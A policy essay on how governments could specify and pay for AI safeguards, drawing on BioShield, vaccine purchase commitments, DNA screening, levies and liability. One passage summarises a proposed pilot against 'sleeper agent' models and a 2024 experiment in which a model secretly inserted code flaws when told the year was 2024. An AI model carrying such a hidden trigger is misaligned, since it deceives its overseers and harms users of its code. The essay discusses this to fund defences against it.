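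Companies agreed to supply the vaccine for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. The fund paid them another $3.50 a dose for an initial share of the supply. A company that promised 30 million doses a year, 15% of the 200 million target, could receive 15% of the fund, or $225 million. GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer joined in 2010. The Serum Institute of India followed in 2020 with a cheaper vaccine. By then the programme had reached more than 150 million children.

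The donors' promise was unusually credible because they signed legally binding agreements and the World Bank took responsibility for paying if a donor did not. This brought q close to 1, whereas BioShield companies without a contract now depend on what Congress decides each year. The fund was also open to any company with a suitable vaccine, so officials did not have to predict which company would succeed, the way HHS had to when it chose VaxGen.

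But the two companies that joined first had already developed their vaccines for rich countries. Most of the money therefore went towards encouraging them to build factories and sell at a lower price, and critics such as Médecins Sans Frontières argued that the commitment overpaid large companies for existing products. The result is good evidence that a purchase commitment can expand supply, but much weaker evidence on whether one can lead a company to invent something new.

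Demand was also much easier to predict. Children are born every year, so health ministries kept ordering the vaccine, and companies could expect to earn money from it long after the subsidy ended. A company that makes a smallpox drug can expect another order only when its last delivery is about to expire.

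## Which AI safeguards to buy, and who should pay

Some AI safeguards have private buyers, unlike a smallpox drug. A developer will pay for a filter to avoid bad press about its chatbot, and a bank will pay to fix its own software.

Before spending public money on a safeguard, a government should check whether somebody else would buy it anyway. It should also be able to describe the safeguard in a contract well enough to tell whether the supplier has delivered it. The case for public money is strongest when the safeguard protects people who are not the developer's customers, because they cannot pay for it through the product's price.

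### Four safeguards a government could buy

An evaluation suite is a set of tests that measures what a model can do, along with software to run and score them. Developers already pay to test their own models. They have less reason to pay for good tests that competitors can also use, and very little reason to pay for tests that might delay a release. If every company used the same suite, officials could compare models directly.

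A contract for such a suite is hard to write well. If it required 2,000 questions about laboratory work, each answered the same way by two outside virologists, the supplier could meet that condition with easy questions. Suites also stop being useful once models can answer every question or the questions leak into training data, so a government would do better to order regular replacements than one large suite. Even a good test protects people only if someone acts on the result.

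Screening DNA orders protects people who will never place one. It doesn't benefit the DNA company's customers and sometimes delays their orders, so a company that screens carefully has higher costs and can't easily charge more. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, notes that federally funded researchers in the United States must use companies that follow federal screening standards. Much of the rest of the market relies on voluntary screening.

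The burden of screening also grows as DNA becomes cheaper. If screening costs $4 an order (an invented figure), it adds 2% to a $200 order but 10% if the price of the same DNA falls to $40.

Officials can check a screening program fairly easily by placing disguised test orders and counting how many it stops. Two non-profits, SecureDNA and IBBIS, already give away screening software, so public money would be more useful for updating the database of dangerous sequences and paying experts to review flagged orders. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want screening to recognise what a sequence does, because a list of known pathogens can miss a redesigned one. That would make the contract harder to write, since experts may disagree about what an unfamiliar sequence would do.

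Private companies pay to repair some programs but spend almost nothing on others. OpenSSL, a free program that encrypts traffic for much of the web, was receiving about $2,000 a year in donations when researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a serious flaw in it, in 2014. Thousands of companies depended on the program, but each had left its upkeep to others. Several large ones agreed to contribute, but only after the flaw had exposed their customers.

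A company that sells software already earns money to maintain it, and a government that paid the company to fix its own mistakes would reward it for making them. Public money is better spent on free software components like OpenSSL and on helping hospitals and small water companies install fixes quickly.

DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, has tried paying for safeguards with prizes. Its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, offered nearly $30 million for AI systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software. In the final, the systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. Results on planted flaws are easy to check because the organisers know what they planted. Rewards for real flaws are harder to design, since paying for each discovery would overwhelm volunteer maintainers with trivial reports. It would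 be better to pay once a fix has reached most of the computers that need it.

Misuse filters inside commercial models are the weakest candidate for public money, even though they also protect outsiders. Developers already have a reason to pay for them, because a developer whose filters fail can lose customers or face restrictions like those Commerce imposed in June. A subsidy would go mostly to work the developer would do anyway. Suppose a developer plans to spend $50 million on filters, and the government offers to pay half of whatever it spends. If the developer then spends $60 million, taxpayers pay $30 million for $10 million of extra filtering.

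The case is stronger for funding a filter that any small developer or cloud company could add to a model, because none of them could easily afford to build a good one alone. The specification for the biology monitor could serve as the contract.

### What governments already pay for

CAISI received $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The models it tests became far more capable over those years.

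The House science committee voted on 25 June to put CAISI into law, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill, H.R. 9363, provides $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the amendment because nobody could say exactly what the centre would need, FedScoop reported. An acquisition requirement would help, because officials would first list the tests they want, how often and for how many models, and then work out the cost.

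CAISI also buys tests from outside companies. Intelligence Community News' *NIST CAISI awards Signature Science BOA* reported that Signature Science, which employs specialists in chemical and biological threats, had announced an agreement to develop tests of what frontier models can do in both fields. The agreement sets the terms for future orders, up to a ceiling of $3 million, but does not oblige CAISI to place any.

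If each question takes ten hours of expert time at $150 an hour, $3 million would buy 2,000 questions. It would not cover a laboratory trial, which would provide the best kind of evidence. A trial with two groups of 430 people, each person attending 39 four-hour sessions, would take about 134,000 hours. Even at $50 an hour for the participant and the laboratory together, that would cost $6.7 million.

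Cyber defence has a larger budget, though it may shrink. The administration's fiscal 2027 budget request would cut CISA's funding by $707 million, according to FedScoop's *White House sets $75.7B topline IT budget for fiscal 2027*. It would also cut $993 million from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, though the White House aims that cut at diversity and climate programmes. Congress largely rejected similar cuts to the institute in January.

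The government has committed much more money to using frontier models than to testing them. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These cover national security work in general, so they don't show how much the department spends on giving cyber defenders access to the models. Defenders outside government have depended mostly on the developers for access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use when it gave selected organisations early access to Mythos. The free use helps defenders, but it also introduces future customers to the product, and the company can end it at any time.

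Export control is better funded too. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $414.2 million for the Commerce bureau that restricted Anthropic's models, more than 40 times CAISI's budget. Most of the bureau's work doesn't involve AI models, but it can afford far more staff to enforce restrictions than CAISI can to assess whether they are justified. The bill is only a proposal, and according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026), the government is running on a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December.

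### Proposals for more money

The largest single sum in the recent proposals is the $250 million IFP wants for a pilot programme against "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a particular phrase or situation triggers harmful behaviour. This problem has little to do with a model's knowledge of germs or skill at hacking. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained a model to hide security flaws in the code it wrote, but only when told that the year was 2024. Standard safety methods did not remove the behaviour. A hostile government could try to plant something similar by tampering with a company's training data.

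The Defense and Commerce departments would run the pilot through a new AI Security Office with fewer than 200 staff. Attacking teams would try to plant hidden behaviours at the leading companies, and defending teams would look for ways to find and prevent them. About 80% of the work would go to outside companies and laboratories. If the pilot succeeded, IFP proposes expanding it into a programme costing several billion dollars.

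According to IFP, the leading developers are racing to improve capabilities and have too few specialists for each to build its own tools, while non-profits are too small. But the military would be one of the main users of these models and would want them free of sabotage, so there is already a customer with a large budget. Writing the contract is harder, because IFP argues that no known method reliably detects or prevents this kind of attack, and the government therefore cannot yet describe the product it wants. It would have to pay for research and accept that much of it might fail.

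A later contract could set more exact terms. Attackers could plant hidden behaviours in 20 of 40 models, and the government could pay a defending team that found at least 18 of the altered models and wrongly flagged no more than two clean ones. A team that passed might still miss a real sleeper agent made by a method the attackers hadn't used.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes expanding CAISI into a much larger body called CAISI+. It would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, for a total of $490 million to $1.05 billion over five full years of operation, including setup. The centre would employ 80 to 150 technical staff, fund research on controlling AI, and send urgent warnings directly to the President.

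Much of the set-up money would go into a computing facility secure enough to keep out foreign intelligence services. It would need that security because some tests require a copy of the model's weights, and others use secret information, such as nuclear weapon designs, that no private tester could hold. Other researchers have suggested that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its models. These tests have no obvious private buyer. The money would mostly improve the government's ability to find a threat, so the safeguards would need a separate budget.

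*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) also focuses on research, and proposes a fellowship and small-grants programme costing about $40 million a year. Kraprayoon would base the form of payment on how well the product is understood, with quick grants for early research and advance purchase commitments only for technologies with clear milestones, such as a secure environment for training very large models. This division is sensible, given that HHS committed to VaxGen's vaccine too early.

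Sherwood-Randall and colleagues come closest to using the biodefence institutions themselves. They want the division of BARDA that Sandeep Patel once ran to fund a competition for new safeguards against AI-enabled weapons. They would also use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President support or direct private industry for national defence. Under it, the government could offer companies financial incentives to build safeguards into their models. If a company refused to install a safeguard known to work, the government could compel it to do so. They also suggest tax refunds or subsidies to cover DNA companies' screening costs.

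The recommendations include no sums, so it is hard to judge whether the money would be enough. Congress had last extended the Defense Production Act only to 30 September 2026, so the part of the plan that relies on it depends on renewal. The recommendations also include defined thresholds for dangerous biological capabilities, but a finding that a model had crossed one would impose new duties on its developer without releasing any public money to buy safeguards.

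Some requests for public money come from AI companies. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) asks governments to pay for places to test new tools, modernise how they buy technology, and support the capacity to manufacture medicines in an emergency. It also offers governments access to OpenAI's biology model, GPT-Rosalind, for work such as developing vaccines and detecting outbreaks. OpenAI could therefore gain business from the reforms it recommends. The requests may still be good, since slow purchasing also hurts OpenAI's competitors, and a public testing laboratory could reveal that OpenAI's tools don't work. A government could reduce the conflict of interest by opening the laboratory to every supplier and publishing the failures.

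Governments should also consider who else would buy these tools when deciding which to fund. Drug companies will pay for a model that helps them design medicines, but few private buyers want a system that monitors a whole country for outbreaks.

### The argument for public payment

The argument for public funding starts from the premise that some AI capabilities endanger people who neither build nor use the models. The evidence for this is strongest for cyberattacks, such as the breach at Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. The danger in biology is still mostly a forecast.

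The safeguards must also prevent more harm than they cost. If AI let half of non-experts synthesise influenza, the median estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey imply that strong safeguards would cut the annual risk of an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people by 0.85 percentage points. That would mean at least 850 fewer expected deaths a year, a benefit worth about $7 billion at the value per death implied by GovAI's estimate. A $100 million programme would be worthwhile if it achieved 1.4% of that reduction.

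The assumption about non-experts is strong. Suppose instead that the annual risk is only 0.2%, the median forecast in the later survey, and that safeguards would halve it. The benefit falls to about $830 million a year, and the same programme would have to achieve 12% of the reduction. That is still plausible for DNA screening, but much less so for a filter on one company's model, because an attacker could use another company's.

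The next premise is that private buyers will not pay for enough protection. Kraprayoon argues that companies will fix failures their customers notice, but will probably spend too little on basic research, on defences against foreign governments, and on dangers that arise when many AI agents interact. This seems right for shared safeguards, though philanthropy sometimes covers part of the shortfall, as with the free screening programs. A government should look for existing funders before assuming there are none.

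The government also has to be a competent buyer. Officials who buy AI safeguards will have less experience than those who signed the VaxGen contract, and no equivalent of the FDA to rely on, so they should begin with safeguards they can test cheaply.

If all these premises are true, somebody should pay, but not necessarily taxpayers. The main objection to public payment is that developers who create a hazard should bear its cost.

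The objection is partly about fairness, because a company as valuable as Anthropic doesn't obviously need the public to pay for its safety measures, and partly about incentives. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $1 billion and cause $1.5 billion of expected harm, but the developer could reduce that harm to $500 million by spending $100 million on safer training. If it has to pay for the harm, it will spend the money. If taxpayers will instead pay $300 million for outside safeguards that achieve the same reduction, the developer has no reason to pay for safer training, and the country spends $200 million more than it needed to.

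This is a strong argument against paying for safeguards that a developer could provide more cheaply itself, such as filters. It is weaker for safeguards outside the model. DNA screening also catches attackers who never use AI, so it would be unfair to charge developers for all of it. Responsibility for a cyberattack is also divided, because the model finds a flaw that a software company left in its product. And if the attacker uses an open-weight model from abroad, US law may not reach the developer that created the hazard, while its American competitors are easy to tax.

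Congress could spend years arguing about each developer's share of the cost, but the DNA companies need a better database now. The government could pay first and recover some of the money from developers later.

### Taxes, levies, duties and liability

The money for safeguards could come from taxpayers, a special levy on AI developers, companies legally required to act, or developers whose models cause harm.

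| | Incentive to build safer models | Effect on small firms | Effect on open-weight developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General taxation | None, and companies may take less care if they expect the government to deal with the danger | No extra cost | No extra cost |
| Levy on developers | Useful only if safer models pay less | Small, if firms below a certain size are exempt | Low if the levy depends on revenue, high if it depends on the cost of training |
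| Unfunded legal duty | Companies meet the minimum as cheaply as they can | Heavy, because many costs are the same for firms of any size | Hard to comply after users have downloaded the model |
| Liability with insurance | Strong in theory, but weak when the harm exceeds what the company could pay | High premiums, or too few assets for the threat to matter | Insurance may be very expensive or unavailable |

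General taxation suits safeguards that protect everyone, and it works even when the dangerous model comes from a foreign or unknown developer. Its practical weakness is that it depends on annual budgets, which can leave an agency without growth, as happened to CAISI with three years of flat funding. For biological monitoring, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a trust fund with guaranteed money and contracts lasting five to ten years. Such a fund could also pay for the database that DNA companies share, since its cost is fairly predictable and a gap of even a few months would be dangerous.

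A levy could raise useful sums at a low rate. If the companies it covered had combined revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.2% would raise $200 million a year. But a flat rate gives companies no reason to build safer models, because careful and careless companies pay the same rate. The government could halve the rate for companies whose safeguards pass independent tests. A company with revenue of $20 billion would then save $20 million a year by passing, and would have reason to spend up to that much to do so. The full rate would need to be higher to make up for the discounts.

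Open-weight developers are hard to charge fairly. A company that gives its model away may earn almost nothing from it, so a levy on revenue would collect little even if the model were unusually dangerous. A levy on training costs would collect more, but it could stop a university or non-profit from releasing a large model with no dangerous capability. Charging only for models in which testers have found a designated capability would be fairer, but it would give developers a reason to avoid testers.

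Levies can also expire. The Superfund programme, created in 1980 to clean up toxic waste, drew much of its money from taxes on oil and chemical companies. Those taxes lapsed at the end of 1995, and Congress did not begin to restore them until 2021, so ordinary taxpayers covered more of the cost in the meantime.

An unfunded legal duty costs the government little apart from enforcement, which makes it attractive when budgets are tight. It works well for misuse filters because the developer controls the filter and can recover the cost from its customers. If compliance cost $2 million a year, that would be 0.01% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion but 20% for one with $10 million, so the government could exempt small firms or offer them a shared filter.

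The duty can easily fall on the wrong company. Senator Cotton's bill would make DNA companies pay for screening, although AI developers have helped increase the danger. American DNA companies could also lose business to foreign ones that don't screen, which is one reason Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend import restrictions. It is reasonable to require open-weight developers to test their models before release, but requiring them to keep safeguards working afterwards would amount to a ban on open-weight releases, because users can remove the safeguards.

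Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also suggest a milder version, in which companies must meet basic safety standards to receive federal contracts, grants or computing credits. This would influence only companies that want government business. Firms that exceed the standards could receive tax credits or some protection from lawsuits. Like any subsidy for filters, tax credits would reward companies for much that they already do.

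Liability most closely matches the principle that whoever creates a hazard should pay. If a developer had to compensate the victims of its model, it would have a reason to look for precautions that no official had thought of. Its insurer would have a reason to inspect the model and charge less for a safer one.

Under present US law, victims would have trouble winning a lawsuit. They would usually sue under state law and have to prove that the model's output caused their injury. This would be harder if the attacker had also used other models, textbooks or a friend's advice. A court might also decide that the real cause was the attacker's choice to commit the crime.

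New legislation could make the claim easier. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required reasonable care from developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. A developer that had prepared a proper safety plan and followed it in good faith would have had a good defence. A stricter approach would make developers pay for the harm their models do however careful they had been, as the law already does with owners of wild animals such as tigers. This would give a company reason to keep improving safety after it has met the standard of reasonable care, but it could discourage the release of useful models.

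Neither rule solves the problem of damages that exceed what a company can pay. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would cause losses of about $830 billion at GovAI's implied value per death. A start-up with $50 million could pay 0.006% of that. Its owners lose the same amount whether the disaster kills a hundred people or a million, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them little reason to prevent the larger one.

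Compulsory insurance would help, but no insurer could cover the whole loss. The US nuclear industry has faced this problem since the 1950s. Each reactor operator must buy private insurance, and after a serious accident all of them would contribute to a shared fund. The insurance and the fund together would provide about $16 billion, which would cover only 2% of the losses from such an epidemic.

Liability payments also come after the harm, so they don't fund a screening system beforehand. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues conclude that liability should not be the main way to prevent biological harm, though it could encourage caution where regulation is missing. It might be more useful against cyberattacks, because an ordinary company can pay or insure against losses of a few million dollars, and investigators may be able to recover records of what the model did.

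A reasonable arrangement would therefore require developers to pay for their own filters and leave them liable for harm their carelessness causes. Taxpayers and developers would share the cost of protection outside the model. Congress could set the developers' share by estimating how much of the danger comes from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's first survey implies that a highly capable model would account for 80% of the annual risk of a major epidemic, and GovAI's figures imply 85%. The forecasts made after the laboratory trial suggest a lower share.

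Given that range, Congress might begin by charging developers half the cost and review the share every two years as the evidence improves. The levy should not fund safeguards against danger from foreign open-weight models, because American developers did not create that danger and could not reduce it by making their own models safer.

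## Whether the biodefence model suits AI

The case for extending BioShield's approach to AI depends on five claims:

1. Some AI capabilities threaten people who neither build nor use the systems.
2. Officials can identify those capabilities in time to act.
3. They can describe the safeguards they need well enough to buy them.
4. Private buyers will not pay for enough of those safeguards.
5. A formal finding gets money spent and work started better than leaving officials to decide case by case.

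A claim can be true of one capability and false of another, so the approach may suit some AI hazards better than others.

### Doubts about the biological threat

The claim that AI threatens the public is easiest to doubt in biology. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that although AI may lower some information barriers, an attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how. The laboratory trial with novices supports their argument, since people with chatbots were no more likely than the others to finish the core tasks.

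A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reached a similar view in 2025. According to *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), the committee thought that AI tools could design simple molecules such as toxins, but were far from able to create a novel virus that could reproduce. Somebody would also need a well-equipped laboratory to produce anything the tools designed. This difference between toxins and viruses greatly affects expected deaths, because a toxin doesn't spread from person to person as a virus can.

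Part of that judgement was soon out of date. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used the Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the viruses worked. These viruses are harmless to people and have very small genomes, so making them is far from making a virus that could cause an epidemic. The result still suggests that a government should not rely for long on any statement about what these tools cannot do.

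The sceptics' point about physical obstacles has held up better. It gives good reason to doubt the largest estimates of the danger, but less reason to reject public spending on safeguards. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves recommend better screening of DNA orders and tracking of dangerous materials, and object mainly to restrictions on what AI companies can release.

They also point out that governments have misjudged technologies before. In the 1990s, US officials restricted exports of encryption software because they feared that criminals would use it. Encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. Mistakenly declaring encryption a threat would probably have done less harm if it had only released money for safeguards, instead of restricting exports.

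The threat to computers is easier to establish. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the public faced no immediate threat. They have not published their methods, so outsiders cannot yet judge how serious the weaknesses are.

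### Noticing a capability early

Feldman and Feldman (2025), in *The U.S. Cannot Prevent Every AI Biothreat—But It Can Outpace Them*, doubt that anyone can recognise a biological danger in time. They focus on protein language models, which generate proteins much as a chatbot generates text. Nobody can reliably tell from the sequence alone whether a new protein would be a medicine or a poison. A filter on the model's output therefore can't reliably identify what to block, and a DNA company that compares orders with a list of known pathogens could also miss a dangerous protein. Well-funded attackers could also avoid DNA companies by buying a benchtop machine that makes DNA.

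This objection is strong against relying on filters and lists of sequences, but weaker against a finding about a capability, because officials would not have to recognise every harmful protein. They could use harmless substitutes in a laboratory to test whether a tool reliably designs proteins with a worrying property. The tests would take time, but one set could support a finding that covers millions of possible designs.

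The National Academies committee recommended that the Defense Department and the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) watch for new datasets as well as new models. Biological tools need good data, so a new dataset gives some warning before the tool exists. For example, if somebody published a large collection of virus sequences linked to how fast each virus spread, officials would begin checking whether new tools could design more transmissible viruses.

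A general-purpose model gives less warning, since its developer may discover what it can do only after training it. The cryptography case is encouraging because both companies found the weaknesses before releasing the models and promptly reported them to the government. However, both companies chose to look and to report what they found, and another developer might do neither.

### Fifteen months to a safeguard

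Suppose officials take three months to determine that a new model's capability is a threat, two months to write the requirement, and four months to agree a contract. The supplier then takes six months to deliver a working safeguard, so the whole process takes 15 months. This illustrative timeline is fast by the standards of biodefence.

During that time the developer can control access to the model, but this control matters much less once somebody releases an open-weight model with the same capabilities. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025 (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

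In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that these models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a four-month-old closed model on short tasks and a seven-month-old one in simulated attacks on networks. CAISI (2026) also found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of the four-month-old model.

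Estimates of the lag vary with the model and the test. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, AISI put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, five months behind on short cyber tasks, while CAISI's broader tests put it about eight months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a lag of 6-7 months for GLM-5.3, a later model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the shortest recent figure, 64 days between the release of a closed model and that of the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched it on a general index.

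Much less evidence exists for biology, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other capabilities. The non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The model refused none of the risky biology tasks that SaferAI gave it.

People could download the capability 11 months before the safeguard arrived if the lag were four months, or eight months before if it were seven. The safeguard might also be out of date by then. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months. At that rate, task length would grow about 14-fold in 15 months.

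However, downloading a model is easier than running it. Kimi K3, another leading open-weight model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 specialised chips. Open models small enough for a single server score noticeably lower. An attacker could rent the computers, but the cloud company might notice.

A late safeguard can still be worth buying. A DNA screening program that arrives 11 months after the capability spreads can protect people for years. But the developer of a commercial model needs a misuse filter on the day of release.

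Officials could do much of the work before they know which model will have the capability. The times in the table are again illustrative.

| Step | Starting from nothing | With preparation | What has to exist beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Determine the threat | 3 months | 2 weeks | An agreed threshold, and a test already tried on earlier models |
| Write the requirement | 2 months | 2 weeks | A draft specification for each capability that officials expect |
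| Agree the contract | 4 months | 1 month | Approved suppliers, standard terms and money already set aside |
| Deliver the safeguard | 6 months | 3 months | A working version that the supplier only has to adapt |
| Total | 15 months | 5 months | |

Preparing the first three steps would save seven months and mostly take staff time. The process would still take eight months, which is as long as CAISI's estimate of DeepSeek's lag and longer than the other estimates. To save the last three months, the government would have to pay suppliers to keep working versions of their products up to date before any finding was made, and some of those products would never be needed.

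If testers also received the model a month before its release, as the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 allows, the safeguard would arrive four months after release. That would match Epoch's average lag, leaving no time for installation. These time savings depend on officials having expected the capability. If it surprised them, the delay would again be close to 15 months.

### Safeguards that nobody installs

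Even a safeguard that arrives on time and meets every technical condition in its contract may leave the public no safer. Moulange complains in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* that researchers often announce an AI tool that will "accelerate vaccine development" without checking whether vaccine developers want it. The tool may have terrible documentation or be no better than what people already use.

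Moulange also describes a RAND study of why biology favours attackers. A pathogen copies itself, while a manufacturer has to make every dose of vaccine. An attacker needs only one of more than 1,500 pathogens known to infect people, while defenders have to prepare for all of them. A tool that helps both sides equally therefore isn't enough to improve the defence. A government that specified and paid for a better protein-design program could help attackers as much as defenders. Tools that trace an engineered pathogen to the laboratory that made it are a better choice because they help defenders and offer attackers almost nothing.

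The government can deal with part of this problem in the specification. Moulange recommends consulting the intended users first, giving them early versions, and running randomised trials to measure how much the tool improves their work. The government could, for example, require that the tool enable 20 public health laboratories to identify engineered viruses twice as fast as they do now. This would give the supplier a reason to write good documentation, and the government could hold back the last payment until the laboratories reached the target.

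Cryptography shows that specifying safeguards in advance can work well, but that people are slow to adopt them. In August 2024, after a selection process that began in 2016, the National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first standards for post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. OpenAI and Anthropic say that the weaknesses their models found do not affect these standards, which use different mathematics. The government had therefore specified a safeguard years before it needed one, although it was preparing for a different threat.

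But most of the installation work remains. Even the two companies that found the weaknesses are still changing their own systems. They had expected to finish several years from now, but have brought that forward to the first half of 2027. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* reported that on 2 December the NSA urged the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their own move to the new standards. The 15-month example would look much worse if it included a hospital replacing its old equipment.

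### What a finding adds to discretion

The history of cybersecurity gives some reason to doubt that private buyers will pay too little for safeguards. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years. Anyone could download these tools, including attackers, but they became mainly defensive because organisations that wanted to protect their systems paid for most of the development, without an official first having to make a threat finding.

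The same essay lists schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the places that remain poorly defended. They can't easily pay for experts, even if good tools are free. Feldman and Feldman make a similar point about standby medicine factories, which companies rarely build for emergencies that may never come. The claim about markets is sound for users with little money and for capacity that sits idle most of the time, but it is much less convincing for software that large companies already want.

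It is harder to show that a formal finding works better than discretion. HHS bought nothing against eight listed threats in BioShield's first ten years, so a finding doesn't guarantee action. Officials can also act quickly without one. The NSA's notice did not depend on any determination, and major American companies said they supported the change, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

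Discretion worked reasonably well in that case because the standards already existed and the companies could afford to adopt them. A recommendation does not help a small water company pay for new equipment. An informal request is also easy to refuse. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, but the companies appear to be continuing it.

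Kapoor and Narayanan explain why officials with discretion tend to restrict companies before funding protection. The executive branch can issue a restriction on its own, but protecting hospitals and power grids requires Congress to provide money, several agencies to cooperate and many local organisations to act. They conclude that the government needs to become better at ordinary policymaking.

Their explanation also supports a reserved fund. If Congress had already appropriated the money, officials could start paying for protection almost as quickly as they can restrict a model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department had the legal power to restrict Anthropic's models within hours, but no official had a fund for the defences that might have made the restriction less necessary. Most of the benefit here would come from having the money ready, and officials could spend it without a threat list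 like BioShield's.

### Whether to tie the money to a list

Jacob Swett and Aman Patel of the non-profit Blueprint Biosecurity argue in rebuilding.tech's *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* that Congress should stop limiting the BioShield fund to agents with a material threat determination. Homeland Security has been slow to add threats, so hundreds of millions of dollars a year can be spent only on threats from an outdated list. Swett and Patel also criticise the practice of developing a separate drug for each germ, which can take years and cost billions of dollars.

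Swett and Patel would put more money into air filters, better respirators and far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that can inactivate germs in occupied rooms. These work against many airborne pathogens, including unidentified ones, but Swett and Patel say that no federal programme for advanced research is responsible for them. Their organisation promotes such technologies, so they have an interest in the outcome, though that doesn't make their argument wrong.

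Swett and Patel compare BioShield with DARPA, which began with a focus on space and later worked on stealth aircraft and mRNA technology. The comparison fits research better than purchasing. A research agency looks for things nobody has thought of yet, so a list of designated threats would hinder it. BioShield signs contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so Congress has more reason to ask what each one is for.

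The Institute for Progress proposed a milder change in *Preparing for Pandemic Preparedness Legislation* (2023), a letter to the Senate health committee. The letter recommends letting HHS use BioShield money for products that work against several threats at once. Its draft text keeps Homeland Security's duty to determine which agents are material threats, so the list of threats would remain but would restrict spending less.

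The same problem would arise with AI, probably sooner. Suppose that the government has listed five capabilities, each expected to cause $1 billion of harm a year. For $100 million it can buy a safeguard that removes 60% of the harm from one capability, or a general safeguard that removes 20% of the harm from all five. The general one prevents $1 billion of harm a year and the specific one prevents $600 million. But if an official has to justify the purchase under a single finding, only $200 million of the general safeguard's benefit counts, and the official will choose the specific one. (All these numbers are invented.)

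The specific safeguard would be the better purchase if the list had just two capabilities, because the general one would then prevent only $400 million of harm. One reason to keep a list is that officials cannot compare the safeguards without deciding which threats matter and roughly how much.

A list also makes failures visible. The Congressional Research Service could count the threats for which HHS had bought nothing only because Homeland Security had named them. If the law had told HHS only to improve the country's defences, HHS could have pointed to whatever it bought as evidence of success.

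Naming a threat may also protect the funding for safeguards against it. The administration's 2027 budget request would cut BioShield's funding by about 15% but eliminate funding for "Disease X". One budget request is weak evidence, but legislators seem likely to find it easier to cut a programme when no official has said what it protects against.

For AI, Congress could use the findings to set priorities without tying each purchase to one of them. Officials could buy any safeguard that reduces the harm from at least one listed capability, and when judging its value they could include any protection it gives against the others. They could spend perhaps a quarter of the fund without any finding, which would help them respond to unexpected threats. If they bought no safeguard against a listed capability in a given year, they would have to explain why. IFP has proposed, in its letter, an outside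 committee of up to 20 experts to review how the government chooses countermeasures, with one public meeting a year. A similar committee could check the officials' explanations.

### Using the time before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, starts from the period when only a few companies have a capability. She agrees that AI could help terrorists carry out terrible attacks, but disagrees that governments must therefore track chips and lock down model weights indefinitely to keep capable models from spreading.

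Her reason is that training the best model of the day becomes more expensive over time, while reproducing a given level of capability becomes cheaper. A government that wants to know what the most advanced systems can do has to watch only a few very large computing centres. But if it wants to stop everybody from getting a model that can help a novice engineer smallpox, it has to watch more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking until anyone with a large plot of land comes under suspicion.

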